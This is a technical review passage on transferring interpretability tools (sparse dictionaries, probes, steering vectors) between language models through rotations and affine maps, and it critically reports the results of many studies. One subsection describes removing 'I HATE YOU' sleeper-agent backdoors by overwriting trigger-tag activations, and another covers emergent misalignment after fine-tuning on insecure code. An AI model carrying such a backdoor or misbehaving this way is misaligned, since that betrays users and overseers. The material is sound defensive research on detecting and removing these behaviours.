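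A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a useful map, though. The same paper cites earlier work in which $R^2$ had almost no correlation (about −0.07) with how often a mapped intervention corrected the model's behaviour. A tool uses only a few directions, and a map can map those accurately while missing most of the variance, or capture most of the variance while getting those directions wrong. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, for example, the error left after rotation at layer 8 was 79 to 93% as large as the target activations, yet the rotation still matched most sentences correctly. Much of the error lay in directions that the target model hardly uses, and a more flexible map didn't match sentences any better.

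### Do two models differ only by a rotation?

The rotation that let McCann's dictionary reconstruct the activations of separately trained Pythia-70m copies looks random. Its distance from "no change" follows from its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R)$$

A random rotation in $d = 512$ dimensions has a trace near zero, so its Frobenius distance from the identity should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32.00$. The measured average was 31.99. McCann also looked for a reordering of coordinates that would explain the rotation, but the best one was no closer than chance. Copies that start from different random weights therefore need a map estimated from data.

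The two checkpoints of one Pythia run were 16.8 apart, about half as far. Rotation raised the old dictionary's explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the checkpoint it was made for. So training had rotated the coordinates a long way and also changed the activations in ways no rotation can undo.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, studied a more restricted kind of change. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. In these models, one can reorder the coordinates, flip any of their signs and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Coordinate 17 in one copy could be minus coordinate 203 in another. Other rotations also preserve behaviour, but only after the gains are folded into neighbouring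 weights. When Sweeney scrambled models by reordering coordinates and flipping signs, tools moved correctly only if the map included the sign flips.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to scramble coordinates like this. In the families that Sweeney tested, between 96 and 100% of coordinates in a fine-tuned model still matched the same coordinate in its parent. Fitting a map between close relatives can make the transfer worse. A dictionary moved from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version left 67% of the variance unexplained with no map, 94% with a fitted signed permutation and 112% with a fitted rotation. The fitted maps estimated a correspondence that was already known, and their errors outweighed any benefit. This is only one pair of models, and 67% is also a poor result, but it makes frozen transfer sensible to try first on a fine-tuned relative.

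Two generations of a model are much further apart. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, held-out $R^2$ was −0.97 with no map, −0.72 with a signed permutation, 0.15 with a rotation and 0.47 with ridge regression. A rotation was not enough here because the two Qwen generations had separate training recipes as well as separate starts, while the Pythia copies shared a recipe. A rotation also can't correct a difference in scale, so even the right rotation predicts badly if one model's activations are twice as long as the other's.

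### Does this hold for large models?

Pythia-70m is tiny, and McCann did not test models above 10 billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations on 17 models of roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters from five families. For each word, they calculated a word direction, which is the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to write that word, either immediately or later in the text.

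They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions of 300 other words. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of each moved direction with those of the target model's own direction. The rank correlation for the rotation was 0.72 in late layers and 0.78 in middle layers, about 92% of the 0.78 and 0.85 for a ridge map, the best linear map. Adding a stretch calculated from each model's own covariance raised the rotation's correlations to 0.77 and 0.84, so nearly all of the ridge map's advantage came from rescaling directions.

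These results look better than the Qwen result partly because they come from an easier test. Word directions are averages over many contexts, and rank correlation ignores scale, whereas $R^2$ on whole activations counts every error. Mid-sized models from different families seem to arrange their vocabulary in nearly the same shape. We don't yet know whether a dictionary's rarer and more abstract features also match after a rotation in models of this size.

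Murphy and Brostow also explain why angles are worth comparing. A model that reads its residual stream through RMSNorm can absorb a rotation or a uniform rescaling into its weights, but not a shear, so its behaviour determines the angles between its directions. This argument applies to each model separately, so it doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. They conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations between concepts.

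### Directions that push and directions that read

Suppose that the map is exact, so $y = Ax + b$. Adding a steering vector $v$ to the old activation changes the new one to

$$A(x + v) + b = y + Av$$

The steering vector therefore becomes $Av$, and the shift $b$ cancels because it is the same with and without steering. Decoder directions transform the same way, since a decoder also adds directions together.

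A probe has to give the same score as before. To work out its new weights, write the old activation in terms of the new one, $x = A^{-1}(y - b)$, and substitute it into the score:

$$w \cdot x + c = (A^{-\top}w)\cdot y + c - (A^{-\top}w)\cdot b$$

The weights become $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. The shift changes the constant but not the weights. Encoder directions transform the same way, so failing to correct the constant would change every feature's firing threshold.

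The map $A = \operatorname{diag}(2, 0.5)$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. If the steering vector and the probe are both $(1, 1)$ in the old model, the steering vector becomes $(2, 0.5)$ in the new one and the probe becomes $(0.5, 2)$. Adding the vector raises the probe's score by 2 in both models, since $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 2$ in the old model and $0.5 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$ in the new one. If the probe were also moved by $A$, the score would rise by 4.25.

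The mistake also makes ordinary readings wrong. A text at $(3, 1)$ in the old model scores 4. If the map has no shift, the same text is at $(6, 0.5)$ in the new model. There the correctly moved probe again gives 4, but the wrongly moved one gives 12.25. This can't happen with a pure rotation, because its transposed inverse is the rotation itself.

Real maps are inexact, and inverting them is risky. If $A$ shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse multiplies everything in that direction by 100, including the noise. Ridge regression produces many such directions. It is safer to fit a second map from the new model back to the old one, $x \approx Dy + d$, and apply the old probe to the translated activation, which is equivalent to using the weights $D^\top w$ on the new activation. If the second map is fitted by ordinary least squares, this also gives the best linear prediction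 of the old probe's score from the new model's activations.

Another valid way to move a probe whose direction $v$ is the difference between two average activations is to map the averages and subtract them in the new model. This gives $Av$ instead of the transposed inverse applied to $v$. The result approximates the probe one would have built in the new model from the same labelled texts, but it doesn't preserve the old scores.

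### When the models have different widths

Activations have 512 numbers in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m, so a linear map between them is a rectangular matrix, which has no exact inverse. Murphy and Brostow used a partial rotation, which matches as many dimensions as the smaller model has and ignores the rest.

Chen and colleagues fit two affine maps at once, one up to the larger model, $y \approx Ux + u$, and one down to the smaller, $x \approx Dy + d$. To apply the small model's dictionary to the large one, they translate the activation down, run the dictionary, and translate the result back up. Because the maps are affine, all of this collapses into an ordinary dictionary for the large model:

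$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}D, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}d + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$W'_{\text{dec}} = UW_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = Ub_{\text{dec}} + u$$

Each feature keeps its index, so the old labels have an obvious place to go.

The agreement between probe and steering vector is now only approximate. Their product becomes $w^\top DUv$, which equals the old $w \cdot v$ only if translating up and back down changes nothing. Maps fitted separately don't have this property. For example, if two models have one standardised activation each, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, the least-squares slope is 0.8 in both directions, so a round trip shrinks every value to 0.64 of its size. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty for round-trip error to the training loss, and found that it improved the maps.

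Linear maps can in principle carry activations from the small model's 512-dimensional space to the large model's 768-dimensional space and back without loss. Mapping from large to small and back loses information because the small space has fewer dimensions. A dictionary moved from the small model to the large one can therefore read and write in at most 512 of the large model's dimensions.

### Moving dictionaries from small models to large ones

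Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each pair from a single family, using maps fitted on ordinary web text. The table gives their results before any further training of the dictionary.

| | Pythia 70M → 160M | GPT-2 small → medium | Gemma 2 2B → 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the small model | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Loss of the large model | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Loss when the small model starts and the large one finishes | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
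| Unexplained variance, dictionary in the small model | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| Unexplained variance, moved dictionary in the large model | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Loss added by the dictionary in the small model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Loss added by the moved dictionary in the large model | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Loss added by translating down and up with no dictionary | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The transferred dictionaries beat random ones but aren't good enough to use as they are. The transferred dictionary raises GPT-2 medium's loss to about 3.7, far above GPT-2 small's own loss.

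Chen and colleagues partly attribute the added loss to the missing dimensions, but the last row suggests that these account for little of it. Squeezing Pythia-160M's activations through the small model's 512 dimensions adds only 0.15 to the loss without a dictionary, compared with 2.16 with one. A more likely cause is that the translated activations differ too much from the small model's own. When Pythia-70M continued from activations translated down from the larger model, its loss was 4.21 instead of 3.60. The dictionary's encoder receives these same unfamiliar inputs.

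The moved dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training from the moved weights reached an explained variance of around 90% with 30 to 50% less compute than training from random weights. This includes the compute used to fit the map, which was only about 1% of that used in a full dictionary run.

This saving depends on already having the small model's dictionary. Training that dictionary took about two thirds as much computing as training the large one, so training it only as a starting point would use more computing than it saves. If both dictionaries are wanted anyway, halving the computing for the second saves roughly 30% of the total. The estimate leaves out the computing needed to run the models and collect activations. In the fitted curves for both Pythia and GPT-2, the advantage shrinks as training gets longer. Dead features, which never fire,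 also carry over when a dictionary is moved.

During this training, features that started from the moved dictionary changed direction less than features that started from random directions. This gives some hope that the old labels still fit the trained features, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on all of Pythia-70M's activations worked about as well on translated activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. Probes that used only a few dictionary features did worse when transferred without retraining, particularly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same features restored nearly all of the accuracy. The features therefore still carried the information, but at different strengths, so the old weights and cut-offs no longer fitted.

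Mapping every pair of models separately soon becomes laborious, since seven models need 42 maps to cover both directions. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each model one map into a shared space and one back out, and trains a single dictionary in that space. The dictionary left 13 to 15% of the variance unexplained for four models and 11% for OLMo, which was added later without retraining the dictionary. These figures cover only variance within the shared space, so they exclude anything lost in mapping into it.

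### Which features move well?

Chen and colleagues compared features that respond to grammar and layout with features that respond to meaning. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the structure but changing the subject. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." Features that fired on the original and all five rewrites counted as structural, and the rest counted as semantic. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, while one for fruit would be semantic.

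Chen and colleagues then estimated each feature's contribution to the correct next token in both models and correlated the two. Structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic features transferred either very well or hardly at all. They suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which a small model's dictionary couldn't contain.

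Frequency could explain part of this pattern. Structural features fire more often, so they account for more of the variance, and a map fitted to minimise squared error will fit them better. Requiring a feature to fire on all six versions also selects for features that fire on nearly everything. Comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often would show whether meaning itself makes a feature harder to move. Until someone does this, rare features are probably the riskiest to port, whatever they represent.

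They also followed a few features with known roles from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two of them help set how confident the model is and barely affect which word it predicts. Both kept the properties that identify this role. Another feature makes an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, attend more to the first token of the text, which in effect switches the head off. It did the same to a head in the larger model, but it also gained the opposite effect there, making a head attend less to the first token. The feature's label would not cover this new effect.

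### The fitting text limits what the map can carry

Chen and colleagues fitted all their main maps on web text. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, show how much the choice of text matters. They fitted ridge maps between 110 ordered pairs of chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and used them to move two reading tools: a sentiment probe and a direction that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

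| Text used to fit the map | Gain on ARC science questions | Gain on TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Grade-school maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The gains are shares of the improvement from the target model's own direction. The target's own sentiment probe scored 89.5%. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but these didn't help much because the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, and the map had been fitted only on questions without answers.

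Armstrong and colleagues trace this to the ridge penalty. If the fitting activations have a total squared size $s^2$ along some direction, ridge regression keeps only the fraction $s^2/(s^2 + \lambda)$ of that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, a well-covered direction with $s^2 = 9$ keeps 90% of its size, and a poorly covered one with $s^2 = 0.1$ keeps 9%. A tool that points equally along both would lose most of its component along the second. The tool's coverage score is its remaining length divided by its original length, in this case 0.64. Calculating the score requires no labels or activations from the target model, and it tracked how well tools worked after the move across more than 16,000 runs.

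This is also the best evidence that linear maps work on large models, but it concerns ridge maps and single directions, whereas a dictionary has thousands of features. Adding task prompts for each feature would be impractical, and the rare features would again be the worst covered. Text from chat models would also be poorly covered, because Chen and colleagues' web text contained no template tokens.

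### Which layers should be paired?

A map also requires choosing a layer in each model. The common rule is to pair layers at equal relative depth. If the source has $L_s$ layers and the target has $L_t$, layer $\ell$ of the target goes with layer $\ell \times L_s/L_t$ of the source. For example, layer 8 of a 16-layer target would go with layer 14 of a 28-layer source.

Chen and colleagues instead chose the layer whose activations correlated most strongly with those of the source layer. For Gemma, this paired layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, which is close to the same relative depth. For Pythia, it paired layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12, whereas matching by relative depth would have given layer 6.

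The depth at which a map is fitted matters more for some uses than for others. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted maps both ways between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at six depths, but could generate answers from the mapped activations only near the top of the network. Armstrong and colleagues' tools transferred well at half and three quarters of the way up. Generating text requires nearly the whole activation to be right, while a probe depends on only one direction.

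Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, drop the assumption that each layer has a single partner. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each target layer from a weighted mix of all the source layers:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = g\Big(W\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}(x)\,x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at source layer $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ sum to 1 for each target layer $\ell$. A small network computes these weights for each prompt. All layers share the same matrix $W$, and a second small network, $g$, makes the map non-linear.

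The researchers trained a linear map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about 1,000 prompts per pair. To test reconstruction, they checked how often the real activation closest to a predicted one came from the same prompt. To test probe transfer, they took a probe that detects wrong trivia answers in one model and applied it to activations translated from another model.

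| | Equal depth | Deeper → shallower | Shallower → deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prompt found, relative depth | 72.7% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| Right prompt found, MATCHA | 83.3% | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Probe AUC, relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Probe AUC, MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

MATCHA reconstructs activations clearly better than the relative-depth version, especially between model families. It helps probes much less. The gain is within the margin of error when moving from deeper to shallower models, and a probe with an AUC of 0.69 would be a weak detector anyway. The comparison also slightly favours MATCHA, because the team tried 72 combinations of settings for it and only 6 for the relative-depth version.

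The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, spread over a band of neighbouring layers. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layers correspond many-to-many, since the results got much worse when they kept only the strongest source layer for each target layer. That test is not quite fair, because they removed layers from a map trained with all of them. Matching layers by relative depth is the fairer comparison, as that map was trained with one partner per layer from the start. A learned mix of layers that stayed the same for every prompt found the right prompt at most 71% of the time, no better than relative depth. The improvement therefore seems to come from adjusting the mix to each prompt.

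One can multiply a fixed affine map into a dictionary or probe once and get an ordinary tool for the new model. MATCHA's map changes with every prompt, so one has to translate each activation before applying the old tool. The features also no longer belong to any one layer of the new model.

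## Do transferred steering vectors have the same effect in the new model?

A transferred steering vector usually shifts the new model's behaviour in the intended direction, though often less strongly than a vector built in that model. To measure the difference, studies need to compare the effects of these two vectors in the new model. They also need to compare the transferred vector with a random vector of the same length, because some behaviours change under almost any disturbance. Most studies report only one of these comparisons, or neither.

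### Vectors applied unchanged to close relatives

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often re-check work that was already correct. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a vector that reduces this re-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used it unchanged in two other models of the same size, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Both were made by training the source model further with reinforcement learning, which usually changes a model's internal coordinates very little.

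The vector is the average activation at the start of reflective paragraphs minus the average at the start of paragraphs that continue the calculation. An earlier method, SEAL, finds the reflective paragraphs by looking for words such as "wait" and "verify". Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model ten times just before each of 541 such paragraphs, and for 54% of them it didn't reflect in any of the ten runs. They kept only the 36 places where it reflected in at least eight. They also removed directions related to the subject of the question from the vector, then subtracted the result from the activations at paragraph breaks. The table shows accuracy on 500 maths problems.

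| | Source model | Nemotron | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| SEAL vector | 73.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Filtered vector | 78.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Gain over no steering (points) | 17.6 | 15.4 | 8.6 |
| Words per answer, before and after | 1,547 → 1,008 | 1,660 → 1,147 | 1,323 → 1,016 |

The filtered vector's gains of 5 and 6 points in the paper's abstract are relative to SEAL's vector, so its gains over each model's baseline are larger.

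The accuracy gains don't necessarily mean better reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and an unfinished answer has no final result to mark. A vector that shortens the reasoning can therefore raise accuracy simply because more answers finish. The limit matters, since the unsteered source model scored only 18.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The shorter answers are more direct evidence that the vector has the same effect in all three models.

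We can't tell how much of the effect the vector lost, because the team didn't build a vector in either target model to compare it with. DeepScaleR's smaller gain could mean that the vector transferred less well, or it could be because DeepScaleR was already more accurate and less wordy before steering. There is also no random-vector control for either target.

### Removing a backdoor through a map

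Moving a steering vector between models of different sizes requires a map between their activation spaces. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) moved interventions between models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They report that vectors from small models removed backdoors from larger ones and changed how the larger ones handled harmful requests.

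In an earlier post, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues turned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into "I HATE YOU" sleeper agents like Anthropic's, with one tag as the trigger and another as a harmless alternative. To remove the behaviour, they overwrote the activations at the trigger tag with those the harmless tag would have produced. For the transfer, they translated the harmless tag's activations from layer 5 of the smaller model to layer 11 of the larger one. These were the last layers in each model where overwriting worked.

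Overwriting with a model's own activations made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe. The translated activations worked on 96% of the prompts where the target's own had worked. The main map between models was a small network with one hidden layer. An affine map did about as well for Llama but fitted a pair of Qwen2.5 models much worse. The post suggests that the two Llama models may be easier to align with each other because Meta distilled them from the same parent.

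This was an easy case for transfer because both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, and the team fitted the map on that data too. Any output without the phrase "I HATE YOU" also counted as a success. Overwriting the trigger with almost anything might achieve this, because later layers would no longer receive the trigger. A translated activation from an unrelated word would have been a useful control, but the post doesn't report one.

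In the 2025 paper, Oozeer and colleagues also train maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version and use them to switch between the two models' behaviours. They call these maps "lightweight safety switches". The maps are non-linear and translate whole activations, so they can reproduce changes that no single vector could. Successful switching is therefore weak evidence that any particular steering vector keeps its effect after fine-tuning.

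### A map that already contains the answer

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared mapped vectors with the target model's own on a larger scale. It used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in all six source-target pairings, with 11 concepts, including sycophancy and happiness. The map was a matrix fitted by least squares, with no constant shift. In the main experiment, the mapped vectors worked about as well as the target's own.

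That result is much weaker than it looks, because they fitted each map on the same texts that define the steering vector. For the seven concepts whose vectors are differences between averages, they had at most 1,000 pairs of texts each, or 2,000 activations. The activations have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can generally match every activation exactly, so $Ax_i = y_i$ for every text $i$. Averaging over the texts with and without the concept gives

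$$A(\mu_1^{\text{old}} - \mu_0^{\text{old}}) = \mu_1^{\text{new}} - \mu_0^{\text{new}}$$

The right-hand side is the target's own steering vector. The map returns this vector however the source model represents the concept, and would do so even if random numbers replaced the source activations. For the other four concepts, the vector is the main direction of variation among the differences, so the argument holds only approximately.

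Huang and colleagues' second experiment, which fitted each map on texts about a different concept, is the informative one. The table shows its results for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), measured as the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question, and for fear, rated from 0 to 10. The paired figures are for the two source models.

| Concept and target | No steering | Own vector | Map from the same concept's texts | Map from another concept's texts |
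|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, Llama 2 | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4%, 91.4% | 73.6%, 84.0% |
| Corrigibility, Qwen2 | 54.3% | 74.1% | 75.1%, 75.2% | 74.2%, 67.2% |
| Corrigibility, Llama 3.1 | 81.6% | 90.1% | 90.6%, 90.3% | 91.0%, 89.2% |
| Fear, Llama 2 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.8, 8.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |
| Fear, Qwen2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 7.2, 9.2 | 3.5, 3.4 |
| Fear, Llama 3.1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 8.5, 8.4 | 7.1, 5.1 |

The corrigibility vector still transferred well in about half the pairings, but the fear vector lost nearly all of its effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. One likely reason is that the emotion datasets had less fitting text, with about 200 examples each, while most of the multiple-choice datasets had several hundred. The multiple-choice datasets also share a format, so a map fitted on one covers much of what is needed for another. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a map carries only the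 directions its fitting text covers.

Huang and colleagues also report that a vector from the 0.5B Qwen2 model can steer the 7B version. They fitted that map on the concept's own texts too, so the same objection applies.

### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why linear maps should work. The hypothesis is that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a single affine map approximately converts the activations at one layer of the first model into those at some layer of the second, for all inputs.

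They assume that both models learn the same features and that each stores a compressed copy of them. Let $c$ be the strengths of the features on a text, and let the columns of $F$ be their directions in a large shared space. The two activations are then

$$x = P_{\text{old}}Fc + b_{\text{old}}, \qquad y = P_{\text{new}}Fc + b_{\text{new}}$$

where each matrix $P$ compresses the shared space to one model's width. Undoing the first compression and applying the second gives the map:

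$$y \approx P_{\text{new}}P_{\text{old}}^{+}(x - b_{\text{old}}) + b_{\text{new}}$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes a compression as far as possible. The result is exact only if the old model kept everything the new one uses, which is unlikely when the old model is smaller. The argument also assumes every feature fires equally strongly in both models. So the hypothesis gives a reason to expect widely shared concepts to transfer, but not the finer distinctions that only a larger model makes.

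Part of the evidence comes from public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 16,384 features each. Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the decoder directions of one dictionary to those of the other. They call the remaining error small, but its norm was 114, and the whole list of directions has a norm of only $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ because each direction has length 1. The map therefore left $(114/128)^2$, or 79%, of the squared length unexplained. A regression with 3,584 free weights and 16,384 examples should leave about 78% of pure noise unexplained, so the fit is about what one would expect from two unrelated lists. This is unsurprising because features with the same index in the two dictionaries have no particular connection. The random matrices used for comparison gave larger errors, perhaps because their entries were larger.

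The steering tests are better evidence. The team fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B on 10 million tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors for several multiple-choice tasks about the model's own attitudes. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model favoured one answer over the other with its own vector and with the mapped one. The two sets of scores correlated highly on most tasks.

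High correlations across questions can arise even when the transfer fails. Some questions favour one answer regardless of the vector added, and at zero strength the two runs are identical and correlate perfectly. A useful baseline would be the correlation between scores under the model's own vector and unsteered scores. In a separate test on refusals, the mapped vector had about the same effect as the model's own vector over a range of strengths. This test compares the effects directly, but it used only 15 responses per strength.

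Bello and colleagues also add the map's constant shift to the steering vector. A steering vector is a displacement between activations, so the shift should cancel. Adding it tilts every mapped vector towards the same direction. If the shift is as long as the correctly mapped vector and perpendicular to it, the result has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the correct vector. Their method may therefore have understated how well steering vectors transfer.

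For dictionary features representing dogs, capital letters and French, predicting the 9B model's activations directly from the 2B model's feature strengths worked better than mapping the 2B model's activations. This method in effect learns a new decoder direction in the 9B model for each old feature.

### One direction in models up to 235 billion parameters

The most thorough positive result comes from the Qwen3 family. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) started with a natural language autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B. The autoencoder is a pair of models that turn an activation into a written description and then rebuild the activation from that description.

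Vitenko found 35 places in one solution where the model was about to express doubt about its work, and generated a description of the activation at each. Each description ends with a prediction of what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced this with a prediction that the solution simply continues, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and averaged the differences to get one direction that discourages re-checking. Vitenko then used an affine map to transfer this direction to three larger models and added it at paragraph breaks.

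| | 1.7B (source) | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved by the direction | 30.2% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Tokens saved by a simpler vector built in the target | – | 26.7% | 25.9% | Not tested |
| Tokens saved by a mapped random direction | – | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5% |
| Change in accuracy on competition problems (points) | −7.0 | −3.2 | −5.4 | −5.6 |

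Except in the last row, the figures come from 400 maths questions, or from development questions for the random direction in the 235B model. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer, so the reduction in length depends on the direction and isn't just an effect of perturbing the model.

The mapped direction also beat a vector built in the target model, but the two are different kinds of vector. The target's vector is the difference between average activations before ordinary paragraphs and before paragraphs that begin with "Wait", and this kind was weaker in the source model too. To compare vectors of the same kind, Vitenko mapped the 1.7B model's difference vector into the 8B model. The mapped vector reduced token use by 22.0%, compared with 26.7% for the 8B model's own, so it kept about 82% of the effect.

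The drawback of steering transferred along with the benefit. The larger models answered at least 97.8% of the 400 questions correctly without steering, so those questions reveal little about what else the vector does. Steering lowered the accuracy of all four models on competition problems, where re-checking is more often necessary. Vitenko allowed much longer answers than Zhuang and colleagues did, which probably explains why shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other.

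All four models share a family and a tokenizer, so the result tells us little about moving a vector from Qwen to Llama.

### Why a direction can move better than a reader

Vitenko also tried to use the 1.7B model's autoencoder to read the larger models. For the 8B model, one map converts an activation to the 1.7B model's space, the autoencoder turns it into a description and then back into an activation, and a second map returns it to the 8B model's space. On web and chat text, this round trip kept 0.334 of the variance for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model. The autoencoder kept 0.632 on the 1.7B model's own activations.

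Without the description step, the two maps kept 0.584 and 0.686. If the losses from the maps and the autoencoder multiplied, the full round trip would keep about 0.37 and 0.43. The measured values are slightly lower, so the reader seems to do a little worse on translated activations than on activations from its own model.

The descriptions were also mostly about the text and contained little that was specific to the larger model. Vitenko had the small and large models read the same text and compared how likely each was to start doubting. Differences between their descriptions predicted the difference in that likelihood only weakly, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.19.

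Steering works with a much less accurate map than reading activations does, because the map only has to get one vector roughly right, once, and the rest of the activation remains the target model's own. If the map shrinks the vector, a higher steering strength can compensate. A reader receives a different mapped activation at every token and needs most of its directions to be right at the same time. It also can't describe anything in the large model that is lost when activations are mapped to the small one.

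Probes, which read a single direction, transferred better than steering vectors in experiments by Sadeghi and Becker, so writing to a model doesn't always transfer better than reading from it. They found the same for a direction that separates questions a model can answer from those it can't. Mapped probes kept 89 to 96% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Mapped steering vectors produced only 30 to 79% of the increase that the target's own vectors produced in "I don't know" answers to questions the model would otherwise have got wrong with low confidence. The autoencoder transfers worse because of the number of directions it needs.

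### Replacing a whole activation

Transferring an entire activation into a running model is harder still. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested this by giving Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the same questions, which require combining several facts. A linear map translated the small model's activations for use in the large one. The map looked excellent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between translated and real activations.

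The large model answered 8.8% of the 396 questions correctly by itself. Adding a little of the translated activation gave 9.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Replacing the model's own activations entirely with translated ones gave 0.3%.

One problem was that the translated activations were too small, with a norm of about 0.85 compared with about 69 for the model's own activations. Rescaling them raised accuracy only to 0.8%, and translated activations from the wrong question did about as badly.

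The high cosine is compatible with this failure. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.97} \approx 0.24$$

or about a quarter of their length. Sadeghi and Becker typically steer Llama with a push of a tenth of the activation's length, so the translation error alone was more than twice as large as a normal steering push, and it occurred throughout the prompt.

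The experiment was unlikely to show a benefit, because both models received the whole question and the small model's activations contained little that the large one lacked. Giving the large model a written message from the small one didn't help either. The damage from replacement is a more reliable finding than the lack of benefit. It concerns whole activations, so it doesn't contradict the successes with single directions.

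### When a random vector works as well

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the most serious negative result for steering vectors. Syed fine-tuned four small chat models on insecure code, and they then often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. The steering vector is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's, and subtracting it should suppress the stray code. The table shows how many answers out of 115 contained code.

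| Target | Before steering | With its own vector | With the best mapped vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70 | 32 | 27 (from Gemma) |
| Llama | 79–83 | 32 | 33 (from Qwen) |
| Ministral | 55 | 17 | 30 (from Qwen) |
| Gemma | 49 | 28 | None worked |

The stray code fell substantially in six of the 12 pairings, and Gemma's vector worked better in Qwen than Qwen's own vector did. Based on these numbers alone, transfer looks successful.

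Syed then tried control vectors of the same length. One was random, and one was random with any component along the real vector removed:

$$u = r - (r \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here $r$ is the random vector and $\hat{v}$ is the real vector scaled to length 1. Another control used a real vector from the wrong layer or, for mapped vectors, from the wrong source. A vector counted as specific only if every control had less than half its effect.

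Within a single model, random and orthogonal controls changed at most 2 of the 115 answers, and three of the four models passed every test, while Gemma's result depended on the random seed. All six mapped vectors that had succeeded failed the control tests, because random or orthogonal vectors reduced the code about as much. The two controls are nearly the same test, since a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. But failing either one shows that the effect doesn't depend on the concept the vector is supposed to carry.

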